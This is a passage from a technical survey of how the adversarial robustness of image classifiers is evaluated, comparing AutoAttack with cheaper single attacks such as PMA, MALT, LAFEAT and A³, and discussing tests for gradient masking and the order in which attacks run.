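Other forms of masking need other tests. Defensive distillation, an older defence, trains a network to give such extreme outputs that its gradients vanish. Its loss did not trigger the alarm for unstable values, but a separate check for zero or missing gradients did detect the problem. Another of Pintor and colleagues' indicators removes the limit on the size of the change and raises an alarm if the attack still fails on any of 10 images. With no limit, the attack could turn the image into a picture of something else, so failure means it got stuck. This alarm went off for all six of the recent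 robust models they tested, five of them from RobustBench, and they judged all six evaluations unreliable. Running the full ensemble only when this alarm goes off would therefore save almost no computation. The alarm may also be oversensitive. Xie and colleagues' cascade later included two networks by the developers of one of those six models, and 17 attacks lowered the two networks' scores by only 0.07 and 0.16 points.

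*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defence. The network is altered slightly so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example. An attack that fails to find these examples is too weak for that defence. For 11 of 13 published defences, the original evaluation failed this test, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed it. An evaluator could run the two APGD attacks on the altered network and run the others only if these fail.

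A large gap between the APGD-CE and APGD-T scores may indicate, without extra computation, that the full ensemble would lower the score further. On eight of Croce and Hein's 28 CIFAR-10 networks, the full ensemble's score was more than 0.3 points below APGD-T's, and on all eight APGD-T had beaten APGD-CE by at least seven points. The gap was that large on only three of the other 20 networks, and it was under four points on the remaining 17. Melis and colleagues' k-WTA network fits the pattern, with a gain of 11.3 points from APGD-T. But this pattern comes from comparing published scores after the fact, and nobody has tested it as a rule. It would have failed on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, where the two APGD attacks tied and Square beat both.

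Evaluators often neglect such tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing tests would have exposed the masking in that defence. One of them plots the loss around an image, and the plot was full of spikes. However, passing such a test is weaker evidence that masking is absent than failing it is that masking is present. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence that passes a popular checklist of five signs of masking, even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that masking is a matter of degree, while most tests return only a yes or a no.

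One common sign of healthy gradients, listed in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), is that gradient-based attacks do better than gradient-free ones. Checking for this requires a gradient-free attack such as Square, whose compute evaluators hoped to save, but a small sample of images may be enough. On Melis and colleagues' k-WTA network, 244 of the 1,000 images survived the three gradient-based attacks, and Square broke 109 of them, or 45%. If an evaluator had run Square on just ten random survivors, the chance of breaking none would have been about 0.3%. The trial would have taken at most 50,000 queries, less than 2% of the number Square used on PreActResNet-18 without success.

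Mild masking is harder to detect this way. Suppose 60% of images survive the gradient-based attacks and Square would lower robust accuracy by 0.2 points, the level at which AutoAttack's warning appears. Square would then break one survivor in 300. An evaluator would need to try about 900 survivors for a 95% chance of at least one success. A test on 1,000 images would leave only 600.

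## Building one attack strong enough to replace several

On ordinary robust networks, AutoAttack's first two stages find nearly all the adversarial examples that the full ensemble finds, so one better-designed attack might replace the ensemble. A *single attack* is one algorithm, but it may run several times on each image, for instance once for each wrong class. Single attacks therefore range from about 200 queries per image to more than AutoAttack's maximum of about 9,700.

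The main argument for a single attack is speed. One run of 100 steps takes about 200 queries per image however robust the network is, so an evaluator can predict how much compute a test will need and can test far more images, as Xie and colleagues did in their million-image test. A single attack is also easier to reproduce, because other researchers have only one algorithm to copy or adapt to a new kind of model.

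Running more attacks also helps little if they all share a weakness. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting ballots, describes a network on which gradient masking made PGD, APGD and a version of PGD with momentum less effective when they used the cross-entropy loss. In one case, the momentum attack left 16% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 255/255$, a limit that permits any change to the input and should bring accuracy to zero. The researchers decided to improve APGD alone instead of refining several similar attacks. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) goes further and states that recent work has already achieved better results without combining attacks, though this is true only for some defences.

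A designer can strengthen an attack through its loss, its choice of target class, its starting point and its schedule of step sizes.

### What the loss should measure

PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. But an attack succeeds when a wrong class becomes more probable than the correct one, and that also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image and a network that chooses between ten classes. The margin column shows the difference between the probabilities of the correct class and the most probable wrong class.

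| Version | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Margin | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | −0.100 | fails |
| Second | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | +0.227 | succeeds |

The first version has the higher cross-entropy, yet the network still classifies it correctly. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above about 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) guarantees a misclassification, because the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability and some other class must have more. A cross-entropy below about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) guarantees a correct classification, because the correct class has more than half of the probability. Between these values, either outcome is possible.

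The *margin loss* avoids this problem. It is $z_{max} - z_y$, where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{max}$ is the highest logit among the wrong ones, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. However, *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found that its gradient can also point an attack in the wrong direction. One part of the gradient raises the wrong class's logit, and the other lowers the correct class's. If they point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger part and may move away from the adversarial example.

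In their illustration, the input is a single value that starts at 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 2 in either direction. Suppose that moving right at first lowers the correct class's logit by 3 per unit and the wrong class's by 1. The margin (wrong minus correct) then grows by 2 per unit, so the attack moves right. If both logits soon level off, the attack ends at +2 with the correct class still ahead. The adversarial example is at −2, where the wrong class's logit is higher than the correct class's. An attack that maximized only the wrong class's logit would have moved left and found it.

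Ma and colleagues suspected that label smoothing was one cause of the imbalance. This training technique replaces a label such as "certainly a cat" with one that also gives some probability to every other class. To test the idea, they trained networks with and without label smoothing, then attacked each network with PGD and with their own method, Margin Decomposition. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

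| Training | PGD | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised the adversarially trained network's score under PGD by 5.8 points, but under the stronger attack the score fell slightly.

### Margin Decomposition

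*Margin Decomposition* splits each run of 100 steps into two stages. For the first 20 steps, the attack optimises only one part of the margin, either raising $z_{max}$ or lowering $z_y$, and alternates between the two across restarts. For the other 80 steps, it maximises the full margin. The first stage finds a better starting point than a random one, and the second ensures that the attack optimises for an actual error.

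In each stage, the step size starts at $2\varepsilon$ and falls towards zero along a cosine curve, so the attack first explores the whole permitted range and then makes fine adjustments.

Ma and colleagues ran Margin Decomposition on 17 CIFAR-10 defences. On every defence, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.54 to 6.41 percentage points more than the best of four other untargeted attacks. It was much less successful as a substitute for AutoAttack. The robust accuracy it left was within one point of AutoAttack's on ten defences but 2.0 to 8.6 points higher on the other seven. The largest gap was on the adversarial interpolation defence, where Margin Decomposition left 45.07% and AutoAttack left 36.46%.

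Most of this gap came from the choice of target. When Ma and colleagues ran the same procedure against each wrong class in turn, the score for adversarial interpolation fell to 37.54%. The targeted version was within 1.1 points of AutoAttack on all 17 defences and slightly stronger on seven. It takes 1,000 steps per image, or about 2,000 queries, so it loses much of the speed advantage of a single attack.

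### The Probability Margin Attack

Xie and colleagues kept the two-stage schedule and changed the loss. Their *Probability Margin Attack* (PMA) measures the margin in probabilities instead of logits:

$$L_{pm} = p_{max} - p_y = \frac{e^{z_{max}} - e^{z_y}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $p_{max}$ that of the strongest wrong class. The gradient of any probability $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so

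$$\nabla L_{pm} = p_y \nabla L_{ce} + p_{max} \nabla L_{cet}$$

where $L_{ce} = -\log p_y$ is the usual untargeted cross-entropy and $L_{cet} = \log p_{max}$ is the targeted form, aimed at the strongest wrong class. Maximising the first moves the image away from the correct class in whatever direction is easiest. Maximising the second moves it towards one particular wrong class. PMA's loss mixes the two, with weights that change during the attack.

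For example, a network with three classes might output logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first belonging to the correct class. The probabilities are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the loss is −0.42. The untargeted gradient has a weight of 0.665 and the targeted gradient has a weight of 0.245. The table shows how quickly each loss rises with each logit.

| Loss | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Third class |
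|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | −0.335 | +0.245 | +0.090 |
| Targeted cross-entropy | −0.665 | +0.755 | −0.090 |
| Probability margin | −0.385 | +0.348 | +0.038 |

At this point the attack still gains a little by raising the third class's probability. Suppose the probabilities some steps later are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The weights are now 0.45 and 0.40, and the figure for the third class has dropped to 0.0075, less than a fiftieth of the figure for either of the others. The attack can move toward any of several wrong classes at the start, and it concentrates on the leading one as that class's probability approaches that of the correct class.

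In their tests, Xie and colleagues ran the attack once per image and gave the first stage 25 of the 100 steps. With a single run, the attack does not alternate between the two parts of the margin. If the runs are numbered from 1, as in the published algorithm, the first stage always lowers $p_y$. Splitting the 100 steps among five shorter runs weakened the attack on all six networks they tried, by 0.23 to 0.46 points.

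The attack's step rule matters even more. PMA, like PGD, uses only the sign of the gradient. When Xie and colleagues replaced this rule with Adam, a popular optimiser for training networks, the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network rose from 67.72% to 71.90%.

The new loss, the probability margin, contributes less to PMA's strength than you would expect from the attack's name. In plain PGD, it beat cross-entropy, the logit margin and the difference of logits ratio on all 29 networks in the study, but MIFPE, a loss designed to reduce floating-point errors, beat it on 28 of them. Moving from plain PGD to the two-stage schedule lowered the CIFAR-10 scores by a further 0.66 to 1.06 points. With the two-stage schedule fixed, replacing the logit margin with the probability margin lowered the CIFAR-10 scores by only 0.12 points on average, and the ImageNet scores by 0.27.

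### How close PMA comes to AutoAttack

The 29 networks were the leading entries on RobustBench, with ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and eleven for ImageNet. The table compares AutoAttack with PMA alone and with PMA followed by targeted APGD. A positive number means the attack was weaker than AutoAttack, because it left a higher robust accuracy.

| Dataset | PMA alone | PMA and targeted APGD |
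|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.03 to +0.37 points | −0.15 to −0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.06 to +0.31 | −0.09 to −0.02 |
| ImageNet | +0.08 to +0.34 | −0.09 to −0.03 |

PMA alone beat AutoAttack on two CIFAR-10 networks and tied on a third. Its worst result was on the defence that mixes two classifiers, where accuracy was 68.43% under PMA and 68.06% under AutoAttack. The wins are too small to mean much. Xie and colleagues chose 25 first-stage steps after trying five values on six of the same networks, and with any of the other four values, the tie and one of the two wins would have been narrow losses.

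However, gaps this small did not change how the defences ranked. Within each dataset, PMA and AutoAttack put the networks in the same order. PGD with cross-entropy gives a different order, moving the mixed defence from third place to first on CIFAR-10.

PMA, the 100-step attack that Xie and colleagues timed on Swin-B, took 3% of AutoAttack's running time there. Judging by query counts, the share would be similar for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks and about 6% for the least robust CIFAR-100 network in the study.

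The pair of attacks beat AutoAttack on all 29 networks in about a quarter of the time, and Xie and colleagues recommend the pair for testing future defences. It is close to the first half of AutoAttack, with PMA replacing APGD-CE, and it leaves out FAB-T and Square. On CIFAR-10, it succeeds on between 2 and 15 more images in 10,000 than the full ensemble does.

### Aiming at the nearest class instead of the likeliest

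AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest predicted probability. These are fewer than 1% of the wrong classes on ImageNet, and the most likely class is not always the easiest to reach. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) proposed a better way to choose target classes.

Suppose the correct class's logit is 2 higher than class A's and 3 higher than class B's. AutoAttack would try A first. But if moving the image by one unit can close the gap to A by at most 1 and the gap to B by 3, then the boundary with A is two units away and the boundary with B only one. For a linear classifier, dividing each gap by the rate at which it can close gives the exact distance to each boundary. That rate is the size of the difference between the two logits' gradients, so the distance to class $j$ is

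$$d_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla z_y - \nabla z_j \rVert}$$

MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting) computes this for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs targeted APGD against the nine nearest.

Neural networks are not linear, so the method relies on their gradients changing little between an image and its adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks, under strong assumptions about the data and only for certain directions. On real robust networks, they found that a linear approximation followed the logits closely for typical images but was less accurate for an image that AutoAttack had failed to break. The assumption may therefore be least accurate for the images where a better choice of target would matter most.

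MALT uses 100 backward passes to compute the scores and 1,800 queries to run the nine attacks, for a total of 1,900. Melamed and colleagues count 9,727 for AutoAttack. In their timings, MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. Attacks succeed more often on CIFAR-100, so fewer images reach AutoAttack's last stages.

On nine robust networks, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke, and on eight of them it also broke a few more. The gain was at most 0.07 percentage points, and on the 5,000 ImageNet test images it was one to three images per network. In two of the ImageNet examples, MALT reached classes with only the 18th and 52nd highest logits, which AutoAttack never targeted. Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 did not change the result on the one network tested.

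MALT helps less on CIFAR-10, which Melamed and colleagues left out of their main comparison. AutoAttack already targets all nine wrong classes on that dataset, so a better ranking of those classes could only make the attack succeed sooner. Any large saving in compute would have to come from dropping AutoAttack's other three attacks.

### Attacking the inner layers

Most attacks use only the network's final output. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) suspected that some defences had smoothed the final output without making the inner layers robust. They used PGD to attack a single inner layer of seven such defences and found that the resulting images often fooled the whole network. LAFEAT, which they call a "unified" attack, builds on this result.

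An evaluator first attaches a small classifier to each block of layers in the defended network and trains it on ordinary images, leaving the network itself unchanged. The evaluator then chooses which block to attack. The next-to-last block is usually the weakest, but for one defence it was the sixth from last. The attack follows the gradient of a weighted mixture of the logits from that block's classifier and the network's own logits. The best weights differ between defences, so the evaluator tries several. Whenever the block's classifier is already wrong, the attack uses only the network's final output.

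LAFEAT also has its own loss, which divides the logits by the margin before computing cross-entropy. This prevents the rounding that can erase the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy. On the CIFAR-10 network where such rounding had weakened an improved version of PGD, LAFEAT reduced robust accuracy to 39.81%, slightly lower than AutoAttack did.

Yu and colleagues tested 24 defences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including several that earlier attacks had shown to be weak. LAFEAT lowered robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all of them. The difference was under 0.2 points on 16 defences and between 0.2 and 2.3 points on the other eight.

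LAFEAT needs a lot of computation to be this strong. The version that Yu and colleagues compared with AutoAttack runs 100 steps for each combination of six mixtures and ten objectives, one untargeted and nine targeted. They report a maximum of 6,000 forward passes per image, against 8,300 for AutoAttack. But every LAFEAT step also needs a backward pass, whereas Square, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, needs none. Counting both forward and backward passes, the maximum is about 12,000 for LAFEAT and 9,700 for AutoAttack. LAFEAT can still be faster on images that it breaks early, and Yu and colleagues found that an untargeted version often broke images in far fewer steps than APGD.

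Each pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to train the extra classifiers adds only as much computation as five more queries for each of the 10,000 test images. LAFEAT's greater drawback is that its results are harder to reproduce. Two evaluators could train different inner classifiers or choose different blocks, and so report different scores for the same defence. AutoAttack's fixed settings prevent this kind of variation.

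### A design from 2026

The search for a stronger single attack continues. Liu and colleagues argue that maximising $p_{max} - p_y$ directly, as PMA does in its second stage, tends to leave an attack stuck, because lowering one probability and raising the other are neither independent goals nor the same goal. Their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), therefore works in stages and repeats the whole sequence several times. The first stage only lowers $p_y$. In stage $n$, from the second onwards, the loss for an image that the network still classifies correctly is

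$$L^{(n)} = \frac{p_{max} - p_y}{p_{max} - p_{(n)} + \zeta}$$

where $p_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th highest probability and $\zeta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. From the third stage on, the attack can increase this loss by pushing down a lower-ranked class, which frees probability for the strongest wrong class.

SDM is closer to PMA than this argument suggests. While the attack is failing, the correct class ranks first and the strongest wrong class second, so $p_{(2)}$ equals $p_{max}$. The denominator in the second stage is then $\zeta$, and the loss is the probability margin multiplied by a constant. The constant has no effect because each step uses only the sign of the gradient. SDM's first two stages therefore have the same two goals, in the same order, as a single run of PMA, and SDM adds the later stages and the repetition.

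Liu and colleagues report that SDM is stronger than earlier leading attacks and uses computation more efficiently. If SDM also improves on PMA, the improvement would have to come from these additions or from different step sizes.

### What a single attack can miss

The evidence for PMA and MALT comes almost entirely from leading robust networks, most of them adversarially trained, and a new defence may behave differently. Margin Decomposition, which has the same schedule as PMA, came close to AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks with few other changes. But under Margin Decomposition, adversarial interpolation scored slightly higher than standard adversarial training (45.07% against 44.70%), while under AutoAttack it scored eight points lower. PMA's rankings agreed perfectly with AutoAttack's, but Xie and colleagues did not test defences of this kind, so the agreement may not extend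 to them. LAFEAT has the best record on unusual defences, but it needs the most compute and is the most complex of these attacks.

PMA's loss also makes it vulnerable to logit scaling. Multiplying the logits in the three-class example by 200 makes them 400, 200 and 0. The network's predictions stay the same, but the strongest wrong class's probability falls to about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds $p_{max}$ to 0 and $p_y$ to 1. Every term in the gradient is then zero in both stages, and the attack has no direction to follow. This kind of scaling doesn't affect the difference of logits ratio in AutoAttack's second stage. An evaluator could protect PMA by rescaling the logits first, as LAFEAT does, but a fixed attack needs to have that step built in beforehand.

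All of these attacks depend on gradients, so none can replace Square on defences such as the k-winners-take-all network. For similar reasons, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) relies on the variety of attacks in AutoAttack, and on Square in particular, as evidence that masked gradients have not inflated its results. An evaluator who runs only PMA or MALT lacks this safeguard, although Square provides only partial protection.

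An ensemble also reveals some failures of individual attacks. Evaluators could see where APGD-CE failed badly because another attack had succeeded. If they had run only APGD-CE, the network would have looked robust. Evaluators can reduce this risk by first trying a single attack on a specially altered copy of the network, as Zimmermann and colleagues propose.

The risk grows if a whole field adopts the same single attack. Researchers keep the training methods that raise their scores, so they will tend to keep any that happen to defeat the standard attack. Label smoothing, for example, added almost six points to a network's score against PGD without making the network more robust.

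## Running the same attacks with less waste

Evaluators can also save computation by keeping repeated or multiple attacks but using fewer passes for each. An attack with several restarts usually begins each run at a random point, even when earlier runs have shown which starting points work on that network. It also uses as many steps on an image it has little chance of breaking as on one the network is close to misclassifying.

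*Adaptive Auto Attack*, or A³, addresses both problems. It runs PGD with the margin loss many times and changes where each run starts and which images it includes. Despite its name, it does not contain AutoAttack's four attacks. Liu and colleagues, who are not the group that designed SDM, published A³ in 2022. It is unrelated to the tool with the same abbreviation from *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021).

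### Learning where to start

A³ builds on *output diversified initialisation* (ODI). ODI picks a random direction $w$ with one number between −1 and 1 for each class, then takes a few steps that change the image to increase $w^\top f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the list of logits. These steps push up the logits of classes with positive numbers and push down those of classes with negative numbers. PGD starts from the resulting image.

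Liu and colleagues ran ODI with 50 restarts on 12 defences and recorded the directions that led to adversarial examples. Their components would average about zero if the direction made no difference, but on most defences the successful directions tended to lower the correct class's logit and raise that of the wrong class the network eventually chose. On three others, including adversarial interpolation, they tended to raise both. On a defence called Regularization, they raised the correct class's logit and lowered the wrong one's, so the attack did better if it first made the network favour the correct class. Liu and colleagues suspect that these four defences mask gradients.

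The first run of A³ uses random directions, as ODI does. If $W$ is the set of directions that succeeded in that run, A³ computes for each class $c$

$$\kappa_c = \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{w \in W} w^c\right)$$

In later runs, it draws the number for the correct class $y$ from a range that leans the same way:

$$w^y \sim \begin{cases} U(-0.5,\ 0.1) & \text{if } \kappa_y < 0 \\ U(-0.1,\ 0.5) & \text{if } \kappa_y > 0 \end{cases}$$

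Here $U(a,b)$ means every value between $a$ and $b$ is equally likely. Suppose three successful directions had −0.7, +0.2 and −0.4 for the correct class. The sum is −0.9, so A³ draws from the first range and gets a negative number five times out of six. It also picks one wrong class at random and gives it 0.8 or −0.8, again depending on the sign of $\kappa$. The remaining classes get random numbers between −1 and 1, which keeps the starting points varied.

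Liu and colleagues tested this rule against random directions and against the opposite of the learned directions, at 150 steps per image. The table shows robust accuracy for four of the 11 defences.

| Defence | Opposite directions | Random directions | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 55.48% | 55.11% | 54.96% |
| Feature Scatter | 40.90% | 38.68% | 38.29% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |
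| Regularization | 24.82% | 9.99% | 7.75% |

Compared with random directions, the learned ones lowered accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.18 points on seven of the defences, including Pre-training, and by 0.39 to 2.51 points on the other four. The starting point therefore matters most where gradients are misleading.

### Dropping the images least likely to fail

Before each run, A³ ranks the images by their margin loss, which measures how close the network is to an error, and skips those with the lowest values. If the runs are numbered from $r = 0$, the discarding rate and the number of attack steps for each remaining image are

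$$\varsigma^r = \phi + r\,\iota \qquad\qquad N^r = \gamma + r\,\nu$$

By default, $\phi = 0$, $\iota = 0.1$, $\gamma = 25$ and $\nu = 5$. The number of steps stops rising at 50. Once the discarding rate reaches 90%, it rises by 3.5 percentage points per run up to 97%. The table uses these settings for 1,000 images, none of which fails, and omits the seven steps that set each starting point.

| Run | Discarding rate | Images attacked | Steps per image | Total steps |
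|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 25 | 25,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 900 | 30 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 500 | 50 | 25,000 |
| 9 | 90% | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 11 | 97% | 30 | 50 | 1,500 |

The first 12 runs take about 215,000 steps in total. Without discarding, they would take 525,000.

AutoAttack drops only images it has already broken, so dropping them cannot change the score. A³ also drops images it has not broken and counts them as robust, so each dropped image that further attacks would have broken raises the measured accuracy.

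Liu and colleagues justified the rule with a test on five defences, in which they called an image hard if it survived 2,000 iterations of ODI. The images that eventually failed mostly had higher losses than the hard ones, and they rose in the loss ranking from the top 60% after 100 iterations to the top 5% or higher later in the attack. On defences like these, skipping the tenth of images with the lowest losses after the first run excludes very few that would eventually fail.

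### Where the tenfold saving comes from

Liu and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 47 defended models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A³ lowered robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did on all 47, by 0.02 to 0.46 percentage points. On average, it used 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. In 14 more tests on other datasets or with the $\ell_2$ norm, A³ beat AutoAttack on 12 and tied on two. The reduction in forward passes was smaller on robust ImageNet networks, at 4.5 to 5.7 times.

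Much of this saving comes from leaving out AutoAttack's last two attacks. On one CIFAR-10 network with 65.88% robust accuracy, AutoAttack took 6,410 queries per image and A³ took 669, or 9.6 times fewer. But AutoAttack's first two attacks should take only about 1,390 queries on that network, and on ordinary robust networks they find nearly all the adversarial examples that the full ensemble finds. A³ uses about half the compute of those two attacks alone.

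The saving also shrank on three defences, Feature Scatter, adversarial interpolation and Sensible, to about 2.7 times fewer forward passes and 1.5 times fewer backward passes. A³ averaged 544 backward passes per image on Feature Scatter, but only 322 on an MNIST network where 96% of images survived. The schedule alone cannot explain this difference, because an image that survives should take at least as many passes as one that fails. Liu and colleagues report using the same settings for every defence, but A³ probably made more runs on these three.

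### When a low loss is misleading

A low margin loss can mean that the model is far from misclassifying an image, or that the attack has failed to make progress on that image. If masked gradients keep the loss low, A³ ranks the image as hard to attack and drops it before the later, longer runs.

The margin can also be a poor guide to how close an image is to an error, because it doesn't reflect how quickly a change to the image can close it. MALT takes this into account when it ranks classes. An image with a large margin that closes quickly can be nearer to an error than one with a small margin that closes slowly, yet A³ would drop the large-margin image first.

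None of the five defences used to justify the rule was among those that Liu and colleagues suspected of gradient masking, though they did provide some indirect evidence on Feature Scatter. At 500 steps per image, PGD with learned starting points left 38.08% robust accuracy, and adding the discarding rule lowered this to 36.72%. In this case, the steps saved on low-ranked images led to more successful attacks than were lost by discarding images by mistake. The full A³ reached 36.31%, compared with 36.62% for AutoAttack.

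The risk is greater on defences such as k-winners-take-all networks, which Liu and colleagues did not test. The loss of these networks changes so abruptly that ranking images by loss may produce mostly noise, and A³ has no gradient-free attack to catch the mistakes. An evaluator could check by running Square on a random sample of the dropped images. If all the images in a sample of 100 survived, Square could probably break fewer than 3% of the other dropped images.

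### How A³ compares with later attacks

Xie and colleagues compared A³ with their single attack, PMA, at 100 steps each on seven CIFAR-10 networks. The reported robust accuracy was higher under A³ on all seven, and on five of them A³ was weaker by 0.5 to 1.4 points. The published A³ scores for the other two are both 71.27%, which is probably a copying error, since plain PGD with cross-entropy had already lowered one of those networks to 68.20%.

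Xie and colleagues do not explain how they cut A³ down to 100 steps. Under its own schedule, the first three runs take 32, 37 and 42 steps, including the steps that set the starting point, so a limit of 100 would stop A³ during the third run, when it has barely begun to use what it learned. But A³ makes about three passes per step and PMA makes two, so the same number of steps gave A³ more compute. Cinà and colleagues avoid this mismatch in their benchmark by counting queries at the model, stopping each attack when it exceeds the budget, and keeping the best adversarial example found so far.

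Three networks appear in both papers, so the attacks can be compared at their normal settings. The table shows two of these networks. The query counts in the two PMA rows are calculated from the settings, and the others were measured.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 network | Queries | CIFAR-100 network | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 65.88% | 6,410 | 36.88% | 3,726 |
| PMA | 65.95% | about 180 | 37.20% | about 140 |
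| PMA and targeted APGD | 65.86% | about 1,400 | 36.85% | about 800 |
| A³ | 65.78% | 669 | 36.86% | 381 |

On the CIFAR-10 network, Xie and colleagues' sequence of 17 attacks left 65.82% accuracy. A³ did slightly better, by four images in 10,000, with a small fraction of the compute. On the third network, also for CIFAR-100, A³ left 34.55%, PMA with targeted APGD 34.63% and PMA alone 34.74%. PMA is the better choice at about 200 queries per image, while A³ gives slightly lower scores with three times as many.

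Other researchers have since reported larger savings. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an attack that temporarily searches beyond the permitted limit, then returns within it. On 105 robust models, it succeeded more often than AutoAttack while using 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. In *Appropriate Balance of Diversification and Intensification Improves Performance and Efficiency*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) found that restarting an attack adds only limited variety to its search, and they also varied the search directions and losses. Their attack outperformed other recent attacks on about 88% of 41 convolutional networks and on all 10 more advanced models.

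### Putting a fast attack first

An evaluator who wants to keep several attacks can instead save queries by changing their order. Suppose attack X takes 100 queries and breaks 30% of images, while attack Y takes 5,000 and breaks 40%. Running X first takes $100 + 0.7 \times 5{,}000 = 3{,}600$ queries per image on average, because Y runs only on the images X didn't break, while running Y first takes $5{,}000 + 0.6 \times 100 = 5{,}060$. The final score is the same in either order, because an image counts as robust only if it survives both attacks.

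In general, if attack $i$ takes $q_i$ queries and breaks a share $p_i$ of the images when run alone, X should go first when

$$q_X + (1-p_X)\,q_Y < q_Y + (1-p_Y)\,q_X, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{q_X}{p_X} < \frac{q_Y}{p_Y}$$

The attack that uses the fewest queries per broken image should therefore run first. With two attacks, this is true no matter how many images both can break.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, proposed a fast minimum-norm attack that could fill this role. It extends DeepFool, an older attack that treats the network as linear at each step and moves the image to the estimated boundary. DeepFool often goes too far and in a poor direction, because the shortest path to a boundary meets it at a right angle. Once DeepFool has found an adversarial example $\tilde{x}$, SuperDeepFool (SDF) computes $w$, the gradient of the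 wrong class's logit minus that of the correct class's. It then keeps only the part of the total change that lies along $w$:

$$x \leftarrow x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For example, if the total change is (3, 4) and $w$ points along the second axis, the new change is (0, 4), which shortens it from 5 to 4. SDF repeats both steps until the shortened change still causes an error. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the median size of the change from 0.26 to 0.09 but raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 25. Most of the other attacks in the test needed 100 gradient computations.

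Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues built two versions of AutoAttack++. One runs SDF before AutoAttack's four attacks and is up to twice as fast as AutoAttack alone. Since it keeps all four attacks, the robust accuracy it measures should be at least as low as AutoAttack's.

However, this version can save very little on robust networks, because the images that survive every attack take nearly all the queries, whatever order the attacks run in. SDF was designed for the $\ell_2$ norm. On the network with the highest $\ell_2$ query count that Scionis and colleagues recorded, even an attack that broke all the other images without using any queries would save only about 1%, and SDF's own passes could use that up. The twofold saving is more plausible when the attacks break most images, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that the speed-up grew with $\varepsilon$.

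The other version replaces APGD-T with SDF and is up to three times as fast, measured in gradient computations. If forward passes are also counted, APGD-T accounts for only 1,800 of the 9,700 queries made on a surviving image, so removing it could save at most 19% of them. This version is also no longer guaranteed to match AutoAttack. Of six robust networks, four scored lower with it, one scored the same and one scored higher (68.4% against 67.6%). Two of the scores fell by about four points, which is surprising because in a separate comparison on 1,000 images, SDF and APGD-T differed on only a handful.

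SDF is also prone to gradient masking, as its designers acknowledge. This matters little when all of AutoAttack runs after SDF, but more when SDF replaces one of its attacks.

### When the order changes the score

The order of the attacks leaves the score unchanged only if every attack runs in full and its result on an image does not depend on the other attacks. A shared limit on time or queries breaks this condition because the last attacks may never run. Random starting points can also change a few results between runs, regardless of the order.

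A³ breaks the condition by design. Its later runs depend on which directions succeeded earlier, and whether it drops an image depends on the losses of the other images in the test set. The same image could therefore count as robust in one test set and not in another.

On networks that behave randomly, an adversarial example that works once may fail the next time. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) examines defences that use a randomised image generator to clean each input. AutoAttack's version for random networks left these defences with higher accuracy than a 20-step PGD that averaged its gradients. The paper attributes this to the way AutoAttack selects its final example. When the researchers evaluated the candidates 20 times and kept the one the network classified correctly least often, the two attacks gave similar results. On such networks, an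 evaluator who stops at the first success may keep a weak example and never try the attack that would have found a reliable one.

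## Choosing the attacks under a fixed budget

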